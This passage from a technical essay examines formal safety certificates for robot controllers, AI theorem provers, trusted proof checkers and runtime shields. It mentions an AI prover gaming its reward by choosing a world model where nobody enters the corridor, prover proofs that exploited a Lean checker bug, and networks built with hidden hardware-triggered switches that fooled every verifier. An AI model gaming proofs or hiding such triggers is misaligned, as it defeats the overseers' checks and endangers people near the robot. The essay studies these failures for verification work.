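Bounds also get looser from layer to layer. Suppose one layer turns $a$ and $b$ into $a+b$ and $a-b$, and the next layer recovers $a$ and $b$ by taking half the sum and half the difference. The values are unchanged, but if $a$ and $b$ start in $[-1,1]$, interval arithmetic now gives them bounds of $[-2,2]$. After ten such pairs of layers, the intervals are 1,024 times too wide. Linear bounds avoid this error, but they lose some precision at every curved activation function, and a large network has millions of those.

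One remedy is to use a small neural network as the controller. Kong and colleagues took about five minutes to certify a pendulum swing-up controller with a single hidden layer of eight units. For a three-dimensional model of NASA's XV-15, an aircraft with tilting rotors, they used one hidden layer of 64 units. Training and certifying this controller, which takes the aircraft from near-hover to forward flight, took almost 23 hours. A small controller adds little to the computation needed for certification, but that computation still grows with the dimension of the model.

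Another approach is to train networks so that they are easier to verify. Žikelić and colleagues and Neustroev and colleagues add a penalty for large weights, because cells can be larger when the network's slope is gentler. The reduction from 92,911 cells to 607 suggests that using the bounds directly in training can reduce the number of cells much further, although the two programs also split cells differently. Such training can reduce performance if the task requires sharp reactions.

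One way to limit the exponential growth is to split the system into parts, and Neustroev and colleagues cite earlier work on certificates for networks of connected systems and for policies built from parts. Suppose a twelve-dimensional system consists of four parts with three dimensions each. At ten pieces per dimension, checking the parts separately takes 4,000 cells instead of $10^{12}$. If each part causes harm with probability at most 1 in 40,000, the total risk is at most 1 in 10,000, even if the failures are correlated. But the proof for each part must hold for everything the other parts might do to it. In a building, the proof for one room can reasonably assume that the neighbouring rooms stay between 10 and 30 degrees. For the joints of a walking robot, which constantly push against each other, the assumptions may have to be so broad that no part can be proved safe on its own.

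## Why skill at competition mathematics does not carry over directly

AI systems that solve almost every competition problem in Lean seem well suited to inventing certificates and proving inequalities. In 2026 such systems also proved large amounts of software correct and settled open research problems, so a lack of general proving ability is no longer the obstacle. But a proof about a robot's risk differs from a competition problem in other ways, and better provers remove only some of these differences.

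### How far AI provers have come

EasyProver, the prover that Ganguly and colleagues tested on PutnamBench, uses Anthropic's Fable 5 model without extra training. The model can run copies of itself to work on parts of a proof, and the hardest proofs used more than 300 copies. EasyProver also solved all six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. On NTP4VC, a set of 600 proof obligations from industrial software, it proved 588 and showed that 9 others were false.

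Since these benchmarks had become too easy, Ganguly and colleagues generated harder tasks. One AI agent writes a program in Rust, a translator turns it into Lean, and another agent writes a statement about it. The proof has to deal with details that mathematicians usually ignore, such as whether a sum fits into 32 bits. With 30 minutes for each statement, EasyProver proved 1,054 of 2,000 (52.7 per cent). It proved 84 per cent of the statements about edge cases but only 31 per cent of the explicit contracts, which state what a function requires and guarantees.

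Progress on such tasks is fast. VeriContest is a benchmark of 1,007 Rust programming problems. When it appeared in May 2026, the best model could prove about 14 per cent of the programs correct at the first attempt. By October, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all 1,325 theorems they derived from these problems. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. Their use of Lean instead of the benchmark's own proof language explains little of the improvement. With the original language, Opus 5.5 still proved 49 of the 50 problems with the longest known proofs.

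*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes work on larger programs, in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after fixing a bug that made the property false. AI systems can also invent the objects that a proof needs. In December 2026, an Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about linear operators on infinite-dimensional spaces, by constructing a counterexample. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that a formal version of the argument passed computer proof checkers.

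Competition problems are not representative of formal proof. Letson, Sarra and colleagues (2026) point out in *SorryDB* that theorems in a working project, unlike competition problems, depend on definitions that exist only in that project. They collected unfinished Lean proofs from 78 projects. In January 2026, no general-purpose model they tested completed more than about a fifth of 1,000 such proofs, given 32 independent attempts at each. Those models are now out of date, and the VeriContest theorems also rest on definitions the prover has never seen, so unfamiliar definitions are probably no longer a serious obstacle.

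### Nobody supplies the formal statement

In the tests of EasyProver and on VeriContest, the prover receives the exact statement it must prove. EasyProver can change only the proof, because the surrounding software freezes everything up to the end of the theorem's statement.

When a proof is about a program, most of the statement to be proved comes from the program itself. A programming language defines what each instruction does, so software can translate the code into Lean. Ganguly and colleagues tried this with solutions to 2,356 programming problems. For 2,045 of the problems, the program passed its tests and the Lean version gave the same outputs as the original.

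The corridor robot's surroundings have no source code to translate. An engineer has to decide that bumps in the floor act like Brownian motion with a strength of 0.1, and that the steering pulls the robot back at a rate proportional to its distance from the centre. If people also use the corridor, the engineer must describe everything they might do. The policy needs a formal statement too, including how the sensors distort its inputs and the motors distort its actions.

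Writing down what a system should do is hard even for short programs. In VeriContest's original tests, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code from an English description for 92 per cent of the problems, but a correct specification for only 48 per cent. These specifications are easy to test because the benchmark contains correct outputs, which a specification must accept, and deliberately altered ones, which it must reject. A world model has no such set of correct answers to check against. Engineers can compare it with recorded data, but the data will contain few examples of rare harm.

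An AI system that writes the statement it proves could also make the proof worthless. Suppose it receives a reward for each proof and chooses a world model in which nobody ever steps into the corridor. It can then prove that the robot never hits anybody, and the checker will accept the proof because every step is valid. Ganguly and colleagues have a separate agent write each statement in advance, so the prover cannot choose an easier one. That works for a benchmark, where the aim is to test the prover. For a real robot, somebody must also judge whether the world model is true. AI systems can draft models and look for gaps in them, but they cannot establish that a model is true just by getting better at proof.

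### Finding a certificate with a language model

Even with a formal statement, the prover must find a certificate before it has any inequalities to prove. Program verification has a similar step, because a proof about a loop needs an invariant. For a VeriContest program that reverses the digits of a number, Opus 5.5 found the invariant that continuing from the current digits always leads to the expected answer, and completed the proof in about two minutes. It had not seen the benchmark's own proof, which uses nearly the same invariant.

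A barrier function serves the same purpose for continuous motion, and language models can find those too. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 105 systems: 80 from earlier publications, 11 harder versions of existing systems, and 14 new systems with five to ten dimensions. In 54 cases the task was to prove that a system never enters an unsafe region. In the rest it was to prove a related property, such as that a system settles at a resting point.

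Their program, also called LLM2Cert, works in a loop:

1. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, proposes a formula for the certificate and, if the system needs one, a controller.
2. Software derives the proof obligations and evaluates them at up to 5,000 sample points. Any violation goes back to the model, which proposes another formula.
3. Each remaining obligation goes either to SMT solvers, which search for a violation, or to a language model that writes a Lean proof.
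4. If the solvers reach no verdict within 30 seconds, the obligation goes to Lean as well. The model then has up to six rounds to repair its proof with the help of Lean's error messages.

The model can propose five certificates in 40 minutes, but it cannot change the obligations.

One of the systems has two dimensions and a controller whose two outputs must stay between $-1$ and 1. It starts within 0.6 of the origin and must avoid a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). The model proposed the certificate $B = 1 - x_1^2 - x_2^2$, which is positive throughout the starting region and negative in the unsafe disc. The system is safe if $B$ increases over time at every point of the circle where $B = 0$, because the motion there then points inwards.

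SMT solvers quickly proved the other three obligations, but this one contains a cosine and no bounds on the variables. Two of the four solvers cannot handle a cosine, one needs bounded variables and the last ran out of time. The language model then proved the obligation in Lean at the third attempt. On the circle, $x_1^2 + x_2^2 = 1$. If $h(z)$ stands for $2z^2/(1+z^2)$, which comes from the controller, the rate of change of $B$ there is

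$$\underbrace{h(x_1) + h(x_2)}_{\text{at least } 1} \;+\; \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{5}\,x_1x_2\,(x_1^2 - 7)}_{\text{at least } -0.7} \;+\; \underbrace{0.4\,x_2^2\,(1+\cos x_1)}_{\text{at least } 0} \;\ge\; 0.3$$

The proof never has to compute the cosine. It only uses the fact that a cosine is at least $-1$.

LLM2Cert verified 81 of the 105 systems, 63 of them on the model's first proposal, without any feedback. The loop verified 57 systems with only SMT solvers and 60 with only Lean. Both numbers are below 63 because the first proposals could use either method.

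To compare the two methods directly, Cao and colleagues gave each of them the same 81 certificates, with up to 15 minutes for each obligation. The times in brackets are averages over the certificates that each method verified:

| Certificates for | Number | SMT solvers only | Lean only | Both, as in LLM2Cert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial systems | 41 | 41 (1.7 s) | 30 (512 s) | 41 (2.5 s) |
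| Other systems | 40 | 18 (8.3 s) | 34 (638 s) | 40 (239 s) |

The last column is complete by construction, since these are the certificates that LLM2Cert had already verified. In the other columns, SMT solvers are hundreds of times faster than Lean on polynomials, but Lean proves many inequalities that the solvers cannot prove, involving sines, exponentials and similar functions. The solvers verified 58 certificates with 30 seconds for each obligation, and only one more with 15 minutes.

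The model repaired many more failed Lean proofs when it received detailed error messages. It repaired 1 of 26 when it was told only that its proof had failed, 17 when it received Lean's raw messages, and 21 when software had sorted the errors and added the exact statements of relevant lemmas.

LLM2Cert succeeded less often on systems with more dimensions. It verified 66 of the 80 published systems, most of which have few dimensions, but only 8 of the 14 new ones. In 10 of its 24 failures, a Lean proof ran out of time, and in 6 the model produced no usable candidate by the deadline. A faster or better model could probably solve some of these.

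### Two other tests of certificate search

This kind of search has improved quickly. *BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025) contains 100 systems with one to eight dimensions, 68 of which also need a controller. With one request per system, Claude Sonnet 4 produced valid certificates for 41 of them. It succeeded on 90 when it could look up solutions to similar problems and revise its proposals after failed checks. LLM2Cert later solved 8 of the remaining 10.

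However, many BarrierBench systems are easier than they look. Cao and colleagues kept only 32 for their own collection. They excluded 54 because the dynamics were simplified or redundant, for example because the controller cancelled the difficult terms or extra dimensions did not affect the rest. They kept none of the nine systems with five or more dimensions.

Ren and Zhao (2026), in *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate*, trained a small language model, with 0.6 billion parameters, to write a certificate in one attempt. Since no large collection of solved examples existed, they worked backwards. They chose a random polynomial $B$ and then built a system for which it is a valid certificate:

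$$f(x) = -\nabla B(x) + S(x)\,\nabla B(x)$$

The first term moves the state in the direction that decreases $B$ fastest. The second term uses a matrix $S$ chosen to move the state along the level curves of $B$, which makes the system more complicated without changing $B$. Training used 100,000 such pairs of systems and certificates.

The language model wrote a valid certificate for 61 per cent of 1,000 new systems from the same generator, in under two seconds on average, including the check. FOSSIL 2.0, a tool that trains a separate neural network for each system, reached 59 per cent and took about 14 seconds. FOSSIL did better on two-dimensional systems (95 per cent against 82) but worse on five-dimensional ones (24 per cent against 50). These results may not carry over to systems that people want to verify, because every test system was built to have a certificate and the model had trained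 on systems of the same form.

### What random noise changes

None of these three collections includes a system with random noise. Cao and colleagues name such systems as an important next step. Kong and colleagues, Badings and colleagues, and Xue handle noise, but they train a neural network or solve an optimisation problem for each system instead of asking a language model for a formula.

The loop in LLM2Cert could in principle stay the same for an SDE, because the obligations are also ordinary inequalities. Finding a good enough certificate is harder, though. Without noise, a certificate only has to separate the starting states from the unsafe ones, but with noise its values also determine the probability bound.

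The two-dimensional system above shows the difference. Without noise, the condition only has to hold on the circle, because a path that cannot cross the circle never gets any further. With constant noise, a path can cross it, so the inequality has to hold throughout the region between the start and the unsafe disc. To use the barrier bound, we can replace $B$ by $V = x_1^2 + x_2^2$. The largest value of $V$ at the start is 0.36, and the smallest in the unsafe disc is about 3.34. Even if the expected value of $V$ never rose at all, the bound could not be lower than

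$$\frac{0.36}{3.34} \approx 0.11$$

This is more than 1,000 times the threshold of one in ten thousand, however weak the noise is. A certificate must rise much more steeply to meet the threshold. Taheri and colleagues describe three certificates from their experiments in detail, and all three are quadratic, like $V$. A language model could learn to propose steeper functions, such as the exponentials that worked for the corridor robot, but these experiments do not test whether it would.

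### Claims that are false or too hard to establish

A competition problem that asks for a proof normally has one, but a claim about a policy may be false and so have no proof. For example, the first greenhouse is too dangerous to meet the threshold of one in ten thousand, so no prover can prove that it does. Some of the 943 program statements that EasyProver left unresolved may also be false. Ganguly and colleagues excluded statements that were meant to be false and those that a quick search for counterexamples had refuted, but an AI agent wrote the rest and may have made mistakes that the search missed.

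Provers can often detect a false claim about a program by finding one input for which the claim fails. One harmful run does not refute a claim about probability, because a risk limit of one in ten thousand allows an occasional harmful run. To refute the claim, the prover must prove a lower bound on the risk that exceeds the limit. This requires another certificate with further conditions, such as the ranking function for MDPs.

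A claim can also be true but stronger than the available certificates can prove. Those of Kong and colleagues, for example, guarantee a probability of only 0.95 for policies that never failed in simulation. A better prover cannot derive 0.9999 from such a certificate, but it could look for a better one. A system that searches well for both proofs and refutations would leave fewer policies without a verdict. But if a policy is too dangerous, either the policy or its surroundings have to be changed.

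### Inequalities with thousands of numbers

Lean proved the cosine inequality because the formula was short and each part had a simple bound. A neural certificate lacks this structure. Kong and colleagues trained one for a five-dimensional system, with hidden layers of 64 and 16 units and 1,441 parameters in total. None of the parameters has a meaning that would suggest a lemma, so the check divided the state space into 342,208 cells and computed bounds on each.

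At the median time and cost of a VeriContest proof, writing a separate proof for each cell would cost about $410,000 and take one AI agent more than two years. It would be better to write one program that checks any cell, prove once that it is correct, and run it on all the cells. AI provers are well suited to proving the program correct, since it is ordinary software, but they cannot reduce the number of cells this way.

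Better provers might avoid the cells by finding a certificate with a short formula, as LLM2Cert does. This helps only if the policy also has a short formula, because a large network's weights appear in the inequality whatever form the certificate takes. Ammann accepts that a closed-form proof may not be achievable for a neural network that controls a power grid, and recommends trained certificates for such systems.

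### Proofs that expire

A mathematical theorem stays proved. A safety proof covers one policy in one world model, and a change to either can invalidate it.

Suppose the corridor robot gets harder wheels, and the noise strength rises from 0.1 to 0.12. Its true risk over 10 seconds is still only about one in a million. But $e^{88x^2}$, the best certificate for the old wheels, now gives a bound above 1, which proves nothing. The steering used to limit its generator, but with the stronger noise the generator grows all the way to the wall. The less steep $e^{50x^2}$ still gives a useful bound of about $3.1 \times 10^{-5}$. An engineer who had stored only $e^{88x^2}$ would have to start the search again, even though the claim is still true.

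Changes to software also invalidate proofs, but a programmer often changes only one function, so the proofs about the others still hold. Retraining a neural network can change every weight. Training and certifying the controller for the XV-15 aircraft took Kong and colleagues almost 23 hours, and a new version of the controller would have to be checked again.

Cheaper provers make it more practical to redo proofs often. Serbanuta and colleagues ran the whole VeriContest benchmark a second time. This time a small model, GPT-6 Luna, tried each theorem first, and Opus 5.5 took over where Luna failed. Luna proved 1,146 of the 1,325 theorems, and the recorded cost fell from $1,792 to $643. An old certificate may also be a good starting point for the next search, as similar solved examples were in BarrierBench.

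Even a proof that costs little can take too long. A robot that makes ten decisions a second makes about 2,000 in the time it takes to complete a median VeriContest proof. AI provers therefore have to finish their proofs before the robot needs them, and the robot has to use a much simpler calculation to decide about each action.

### Why ARIA stopped paying for specialised AI

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme originally assumed that AI systems would need special training for this work. According to its programme page, ARIA planned to award £18 million to a non-profit to develop the necessary machine learning, but it has since cancelled that part of the programme. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that frontier AI had advanced faster than expected, so ARIA would achieve more by extending the tools than by building specialised AI to use them. Ammann confirms in the May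 2026 thesis that the £18 million went to tooling instead.

Later results support this decision. EasyProver, LLM2Cert and the VeriContest proofs all used general-purpose models without extra training. Certificate search can also benefit from each new model immediately, even an untrusted one, because the same checker accepts or rejects its proposals.

The tooling project now has to supply much of what provers lack. One part aims to create a common language for world models that can be discrete or continuous, random or nondeterministic, and can contain neural networks. Ammann compares this ambition with the relational model of 1970, the basis of SQL databases. Another part is developing ways for people and AI systems to write models together and for people to find hidden assumptions in them. In May 2026 the common language was still a research goal, and the programme is due to end in late 2027.

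## What a trustworthy checker has to cover

The certificate $e^{50x^2}$ proves that the corridor robot hits a wall within 10 seconds with probability at most $2.24 \times 10^{-5}$. Suppose an engineer sends a customer this result in a file with the drift, the noise strength, the starting point, the walls, the horizon, the certificate and the bound. To draw a conclusion about the robot from this file, the customer needs to do more than check the inequality for the generator.

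| Step | What the customer has to trust | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the file | The parser | The file contains the variance of the noise, but the parser reads it as the strength |
| Interpreting it | The definitions of the model and the claim | "Within 10 seconds" covers only the position at the end |
| Calculating | The arithmetic | The program rounds $e^{12.5}$ up, so the bound comes out too low |
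| Checking the inequality | The method of covering every state | The check covers only a grid of points |
| Drawing the conclusion | The theorem behind the certificate | The theorem is false, as the one about control barrier functions was |
| Running the policy | The match between proof and robot | The robot runs a newer network than the one in the proof |

An error in the first step can make the whole result worthless. Noise with a variance of 0.1 per second has a strength of about 0.32, the square root of the variance. If the parser reads 0.1 as the strength, every later step can be correct and the customer still gets a valid proof about a much steadier robot than the real one, which hits a wall on most 10-second trips.

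### Three kinds of checker

Lean's *kernel* is the small program that accepts or rejects complete proofs. One way to build a checker is to write the whole argument as a Lean proof, from the definition of the robot's motion to the bound, and let the kernel check it. The inequality for $e^{50x^2}$ then takes one line. With $u = 50x^2$, the generator is $0.5\,(1-2u)\,e^u$, which is at most 0.5 because $1 - 2u \le 1 - u \le e^{-u}$.

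The customer still has to trust the kernel, the axioms and the statement of the theorem. Checking a proof with several kernels reduces the risk that a faulty kernel accepts a false proof. *A Formally Verified Library of Mathematical Finance in Lean 4* (Coelho, 2026) submits one of the library's theorems to every kernel bundled with Lean, so a false proof would have to pass all of them. The customer also has to trust the software around the kernel. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in older versions of Lean that let a proof command report success although no theorem had passed the kernel. At least three proofs claimed for the AI prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 exploited this bug.

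A second design is to prove once that a program accepts only valid certificates, then compile the program and run it on each certificate. The checker that Chatterjee and colleagues built for MDPs works this way. The customer also has to trust the compiler and the processor. Lean's `native_decide` command accepts a compiled program's answer as part of a proof. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, known bugs in the compiled code have led to proofs of "false", from which any statement follows.

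In a third design, a fast unverified program computes the result and logs its intermediate steps, which a verified program then replays. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) uses this design for bounds on neural networks. An outside solver computes linear bounds, and a Lean program confirms that they are valid and that the final bound follows. For a small classifier of handwritten digits, checking took an average of 0.032 milliseconds per image. On 30 harder problems, the unverified solver proved 13, while the methods that ran in Lean proved 6. Those 6 still depend on trusting the arithmetic, because the Lean program used ordinary floating-point numbers, whose operations Lean's kernel cannot verify.

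The five-dimensional certificate of Kong and colleagues, with its 342,208 cells, gives a rough idea of the costs:

| Design | Trusted code | Data to check | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel checks a full proof | Kernel | A proof for each cell | 4 days, at one second per cell |
| Compiled checker reads a certificate | Kernel, compiler | About 27 MB for the corners of the cells | 4 minutes, at 1,400 cells per second |
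| Compiled checker replays a log | Kernel, compiler | About 470 MB with bounds for each hidden unit | Less computing per cell, but more reading |

The speeds are assumptions. The figure of 1,400 per second is the rate Vertovec and colleagues reached on their hardest problem, which had no noise. A full proof is practical for a short formula, but a large neural certificate needs a compiled checker.

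### Fractions, rounding and intervals

Exact fractions avoid rounding errors but can become very long. Squaring a fraction doubles its digits, so ten squarings turn a 16-digit numerator into one with about 16,000 digits. Many numbers are not fractions at all, including the $e^{12.5}$ in the robot's bound, $6/e^{12.5}$. A checker can still use fractions if it errs on the safe side. The series

$$e^{12.5} = 1 + 12.5 + \frac{12.5^2}{2} + \frac{12.5^3}{6} + \dots$$

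has only positive terms, so stopping early gives a number that is too small. Dividing by it makes the bound too high, which is safe. The first eleven terms add up to about 79,700, and $6/79{,}700$ is about $7.5 \times 10^{-5}$. This already proves that the risk is below one in ten thousand.

*Outward rounding* keeps numbers short by applying the safe rounding used in the MDP certificates to both ends of an interval. With three digits, $e^{12.5}$ lies between 268,000 and 269,000, so $6/e^{12.5}$ lies between $2.23 \times 10^{-5}$ and $2.24 \times 10^{-5}$, and the upper end is a sound bound. George and colleagues proved in Lean that their 32-bit interval operations always enclose the exact result. For tight bounds on functions such as exponentials, they can call an outside library, which they list separately as something that must be trusted.

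### The network in the proof and the network on the robot

Proofs about neural networks usually treat them as functions of real numbers, but computers run them in floating point. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show that a verifier can bound the real-valued network correctly and still be wrong about the one that runs. In 32-bit arithmetic, $2^{24} + 1$ rounds to $2^{24}$, so the order of operations matters:

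$$(2^{24} + 1) - 2^{24} = 0 \qquad\text{but}\qquad (2^{24} - 2^{24}) + 1 = 1$$

A verifier that uses the second order gets the interval $[1,1]$, but a robot that uses the first gets 0, which lies outside that interval. Outward rounding doesn't help, because the verifier's calculation is exact. Chips that add many numbers in parallel may change the order from one run to the next.

Szász and colleagues built networks with a hidden switch that makes them behave well in real arithmetic but badly on a particular kind of hardware. These networks fooled every verifier the team tested. A steering network of this kind could drive the robot into the corridor wall when run on that hardware, even though the proof shows it steering towards the centre.

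Without sabotage, the differences are usually tiny, and the proof can allow for them. We replace the robot's drift $-x$ by $-x + e$, where $e$ is any error of up to 1 millimetre per second. This adds $e\,V'(x)$ to the generator, whose maximum rises from 0.5 to 0.5001, and the bound is still $2.24 \times 10^{-5}$. But somebody must then prove that the running network's error stays below this limit for every order of operations the chip might use.

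George and colleagues supply part of such a proof by defining 32-bit arithmetic bit by bit in Lean and proving that its basic operations return the correctly rounded result, unless a number becomes too large or invalid. The proof doesn't cover whether a real processor behaves like this definition, and for graphics cards they explicitly assume that it does. The bit-level arithmetic is also slow. One stage of a search for a safe controller took 0.015 seconds in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and about 20 minutes in Lean.

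Converting a network between file formats can introduce further differences. Some tools export a network by recording the operations of a single run, so they can miss any branch that run did not take. One stretch goal in Dalrymple's thesis is therefore a compiler that turns the verified network into a program with high assurance that it computes exactly the same function. Szász and colleagues also mention fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers as whole multiples of a small unit. Its rounding errors have known limits, and additions are exact in any order as long as no number gets too large.

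### How much of the probability theory is formalised

The kernel can check the whole argument only if the barrier bound is itself a theorem in Lean. For continuous time, that theorem depends on a large body of probability theory, much of which has been formalised only since 2025.

Degenne, Ledvinka and colleagues (2025), in *Formalization of Brownian motion in Lean*, proved that Brownian motion exists and has continuous paths. They also proved that it starts afresh at any fixed time, independently of its past. They left the *strong Markov property* for later. This property extends the fresh start to random times, such as the moment a robot first touches a wall.

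The next step was Itô's formula, the chain rule for random motion and the source of the generator's second-derivative term. *A Machine-Checked Itô Calculus for Brownian Motion* (Coelho, June 2026) proved it for functions of Brownian motion and time with bounded derivatives. This excludes even $x^2$, whose slope is unbounded. It also excludes the corridor robot, because its position follows an SDE with a drift. The standard remedy for unbounded derivatives is *localisation*, which stops the process when it leaves a bounded region, applies the formula up to that moment, and then lets the region grow.

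By November, Coelho's finance library had carried out this step. It now contains Itô's formula for every function with continuous second derivatives, and for many processes with a drift. A bound on harm in continuous time still needs several other results:

- **Solutions of SDEs with continuous paths.** The library proves that many SDEs have exactly one solution over any horizon, but only in an averaged sense that does not describe individual paths. It constructs paths for short horizons, which for the corridor robot means less than one second. The robot's SDE has the same form as the Vasicek model of interest rates. *formal-mathfin* (Coelho, 2026), the library's project page, says that the library uses the known solution of that model without proving that it solves the equation.
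- **Dynkin's formula at an exit time.** The barrier bound stops the robot when $V$ first reaches its value at the wall. Localisation already uses such exit times, so many of the ingredients are there, but somebody has to turn them into the bound.
- **Several dimensions.** The library assumes the general two-dimensional Itô formula instead of proving it.
- **Jumps.** The library states what a process with random jumps should satisfy and derives option prices from that, but it constructs such a process only for the case without jumps. The greenhouse also has forced jumps, and its equation changes at each one. Xia and Cosner's proof restarts at every contact, which calls for the strong Markov property.

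These gaps could close quickly. The formula that includes $x^2$ came five months after the one that excluded it, and Coelho wrote the library with the help of an AI coding assistant. Models that move in steps need less new theory, because Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, already covers martingales and Doob's theorems about them. In the meantime, an engineer can declare the barrier bound as an axiom and have Lean check everything else, so that the customer knows exactly which theorem to examine on paper.

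### A common language for certificates

ARIA wants one language for many kinds of evidence, so that an AI system can use whatever sound argument works. Dalrymple's list includes barrier functions, supermartingales, proof logs from SMT solvers (in the Alethe and LFSC formats), branch-and-bound certificates and bound propagation.

In a typical claim in this language, if condition $A$ holds at time $t_0$, then the probability of condition $B$ at time $t_1$ lies in a given range. If the state records whether the robot has ever hit a wall, such a claim can also cover harm between the two times. Engineers can also combine proofs of such claims. Suppose one proof shows that the robot reaches the end of a corridor unharmed and near the centre line, except with probability at most $3 \times 10^{-5}$. A second proof assumes the robot enters the next corridor in that state and bounds the risk there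 at $4 \times 10^{-5}$. The risk for both corridors is then at most $7 \times 10^{-5}$.

For the corridor robot, a common format would have to contain at least:

- the world model, with units and the exact meaning of each field;
- the policy, including its weights, number format and order of operations;
- the starting states, the harm event, the horizon and the bound;
- the certificate and the evidence for each proof obligation;
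- the theorem that turns these obligations into the bound, with all its assumptions.

Different tools may prove the inequality in different regions, such as a solver near the centre and bound propagation near the walls. Each tool then has to state its result in the same form, as a claim that the inequality holds at every point of a given region. The checker has to confirm that these regions leave no gap. For example, if one proof covers $|x| < 0.3$ and the other covers $|x| > 0.3$, neither covers a robot at exactly 0.3 metres.

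A customer also needs to know that the proof applies to the actual robot in the corridor. Ammann lists this as an open problem, along with how a company can prove a claim to outsiders without revealing its model or policy. One partial solution is for the certificate to include a cryptographic fingerprint of the policy file, which the robot checks against its own file at start-up. This detects a replaced network, but not a chip that computes the right network differently.

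### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Even a perfect checker can only confirm the statement it receives. Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for faulty statements in five Lean benchmarks and their many copies, about 10,000 problems in all. Their software raised 4,833 warnings. Many may be harmless, and some concern the same problem in several copies, but in 398 cases the software proved that something was wrong. Some statements were false, and others were true only because their assumptions contradicted each other. One problem assumed that a number was the smallest period of a sequence, but the definition counted 0 as a period of every sequence, so no positive number could qualify.

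Lean's conventions make some of these mistakes easy. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so $2 - 3 = 0$, and dividing by zero also gives zero. The barrier bound is $(V_0 + cT)/M$, where $M$ is the value of the certificate at the wall. If an engineer enters $M = 0$ by mistake, Lean evaluates the bound as 0 and accepts a proof that this number is below one in ten thousand. The statement therefore has to bound the probability of hitting a wall, not only the formula, and the barrier theorem has to require that $M$ is positive.

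A claim about every starting state is also trivially true if there are none. An engineer who asks for positions above 0.1 "and" below $-0.1$, but means "or", can prove any bound. Similarly, a theorem about option prices in Coelho's library assumed that a condition holds for every number of time steps, including zero, where it always fails. No market could satisfy that assumption, yet the theorem passed every automatic test, and a reviewer found the mistake only by reading the statement. A certificate format can guard against this by requiring an example that satisfies all the assumptions. Coelho now supplies such an example for one of the library's main theorems.

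With AI provers, such mistakes are both more dangerous and easier to find. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recall that Aristotle, an AI prover, solved one of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems by proving a formal version weaker than he had intended. Nobody had noticed the difference until the proof turned out to be trivial. A robot's operator can test a formal statement in a similar way, by asking the prover to establish the bound for a corridor only 2 centimetres wide. The robot would hit a wall there almost immediately, so if the prover succeeds, the statement is wrong.

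## Dividing the proof between design and operation

If a policy changes often or is too large to verify, engineers can prove less in advance and check more during operation. A *gate* permits or blocks each proposed action before the system carries it out. If the gate blocks an action, the system instead uses an action from a *fallback policy* that engineers have already proved safe.

| Arrangement | Proved in advance | Checked for each action | Assumed, besides a correct world model |
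|---|---|---|---|
| Proved policy | A risk bound for this policy over the whole horizon | Nothing | The policy stays the same and reads the state correctly |
| Shield | A certificate, and an acceptable action in every state | One inequality | The gate knows the present state |
| Short-horizon analysis | Little or nothing | The risk over the next few steps | No danger lies beyond those steps |
| Simplex design | A risk bound for the fallback policy | Whether the fallback would still be safe after this action | The gate knows the state and switches early enough |

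### A policy computed before take-off

ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration developed to succeed the present collision-avoidance system on airliners, does nearly all its computation before flight. Its designers model an encounter between two aircraft as an MDP. The state includes the difference in altitude, both climb rates and the time until the aircraft are dangerously close horizontally. The actions are instructions to the pilot, such as "climb", or no instruction at all. Software computes the expected cost of every action in every state, with a very high cost for a collision and small ones for unnecessary alerts and reversed instructions. In flight, the system only looks up these expected costs in a table and picks the action with the lowest one.

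In its developers' simulations, ACAS X gave fewer unnecessary alerts than its predecessor and reduced the risk of collision. But the table minimises a weighted penalty, which does not prove that the risk is below a threshold. In 2015 a team that included Platzer used a hybrid model to prove which instructions are safe in which situations. They found cases where the version they examined gave an instruction that conflicted with their theorem.

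### Why one inequality per action is enough

A shield can bound the risk of a policy that nobody has analysed. It uses a certificate $V$ that is never negative and equals 1 in every harmful state. In state $s$, the gate permits action $a$ only if

$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s') \;\le\; V(s)$$

The policy may be a neural network, a person or an adversary, and its choices may depend on the whole history $h_t$. Whatever it proposes, the action that the system takes has passed the check, so

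$$\mathbb{E}[V(s_{t+1}) \mid h_t] \;\le\; V(s_t)$$

Averaging over all histories gives $\mathbb{E}[V(s_{t+1})] \le \mathbb{E}[V(s_t)]$, and repeating this from the first step to step $T$ gives $\mathbb{E}[V(s_T)] \le V(s_0)$. Harm is permanent, so each run that has come to harm by step $T$ contributes 1 to this average, and every other run contributes at least 0. Therefore

$$\Pr[\text{harm by step } T] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[V(s_T)] \;\le\; V(s_0)$$

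The bound is the same for every $T$, so it also covers an unlimited horizon. As with Baheri and Wei's filter, the policy's choices cannot depend on future random outcomes, and an action must have the same effects regardless of what proposes it. The fallback's actions must also satisfy the inequality.

The machine's certificate passed the one-step test with values of 0.006 for Normal and 0.06 for Degraded. Suppose a new policy proposes the action "rush" in Normal, which leads to Degraded with probability 0.2 and otherwise to Finished. The expected certificate value after "rush" is 0.2 × 0.06 = 0.012, which exceeds 0.006, so the gate blocks the action. If "rush" led to Degraded with probability 0.08, the expected value would be 0.0048 and the gate would permit it.

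The first version of "rush" really is too dangerous for this bound. A policy that always rushes in Normal and always continues in Degraded has a risk of about 0.0123 when it starts in Normal, about twice the certified bound of 0.006.

A gate that checked only for immediate harm would wrongly permit "rush", because "rush" never leads directly to Harm. It might also block "continue" in Degraded, which causes harm immediately with probability 0.05. The certificate permits "continue" because the value for Degraded already includes that risk.

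### Allowances and budgets

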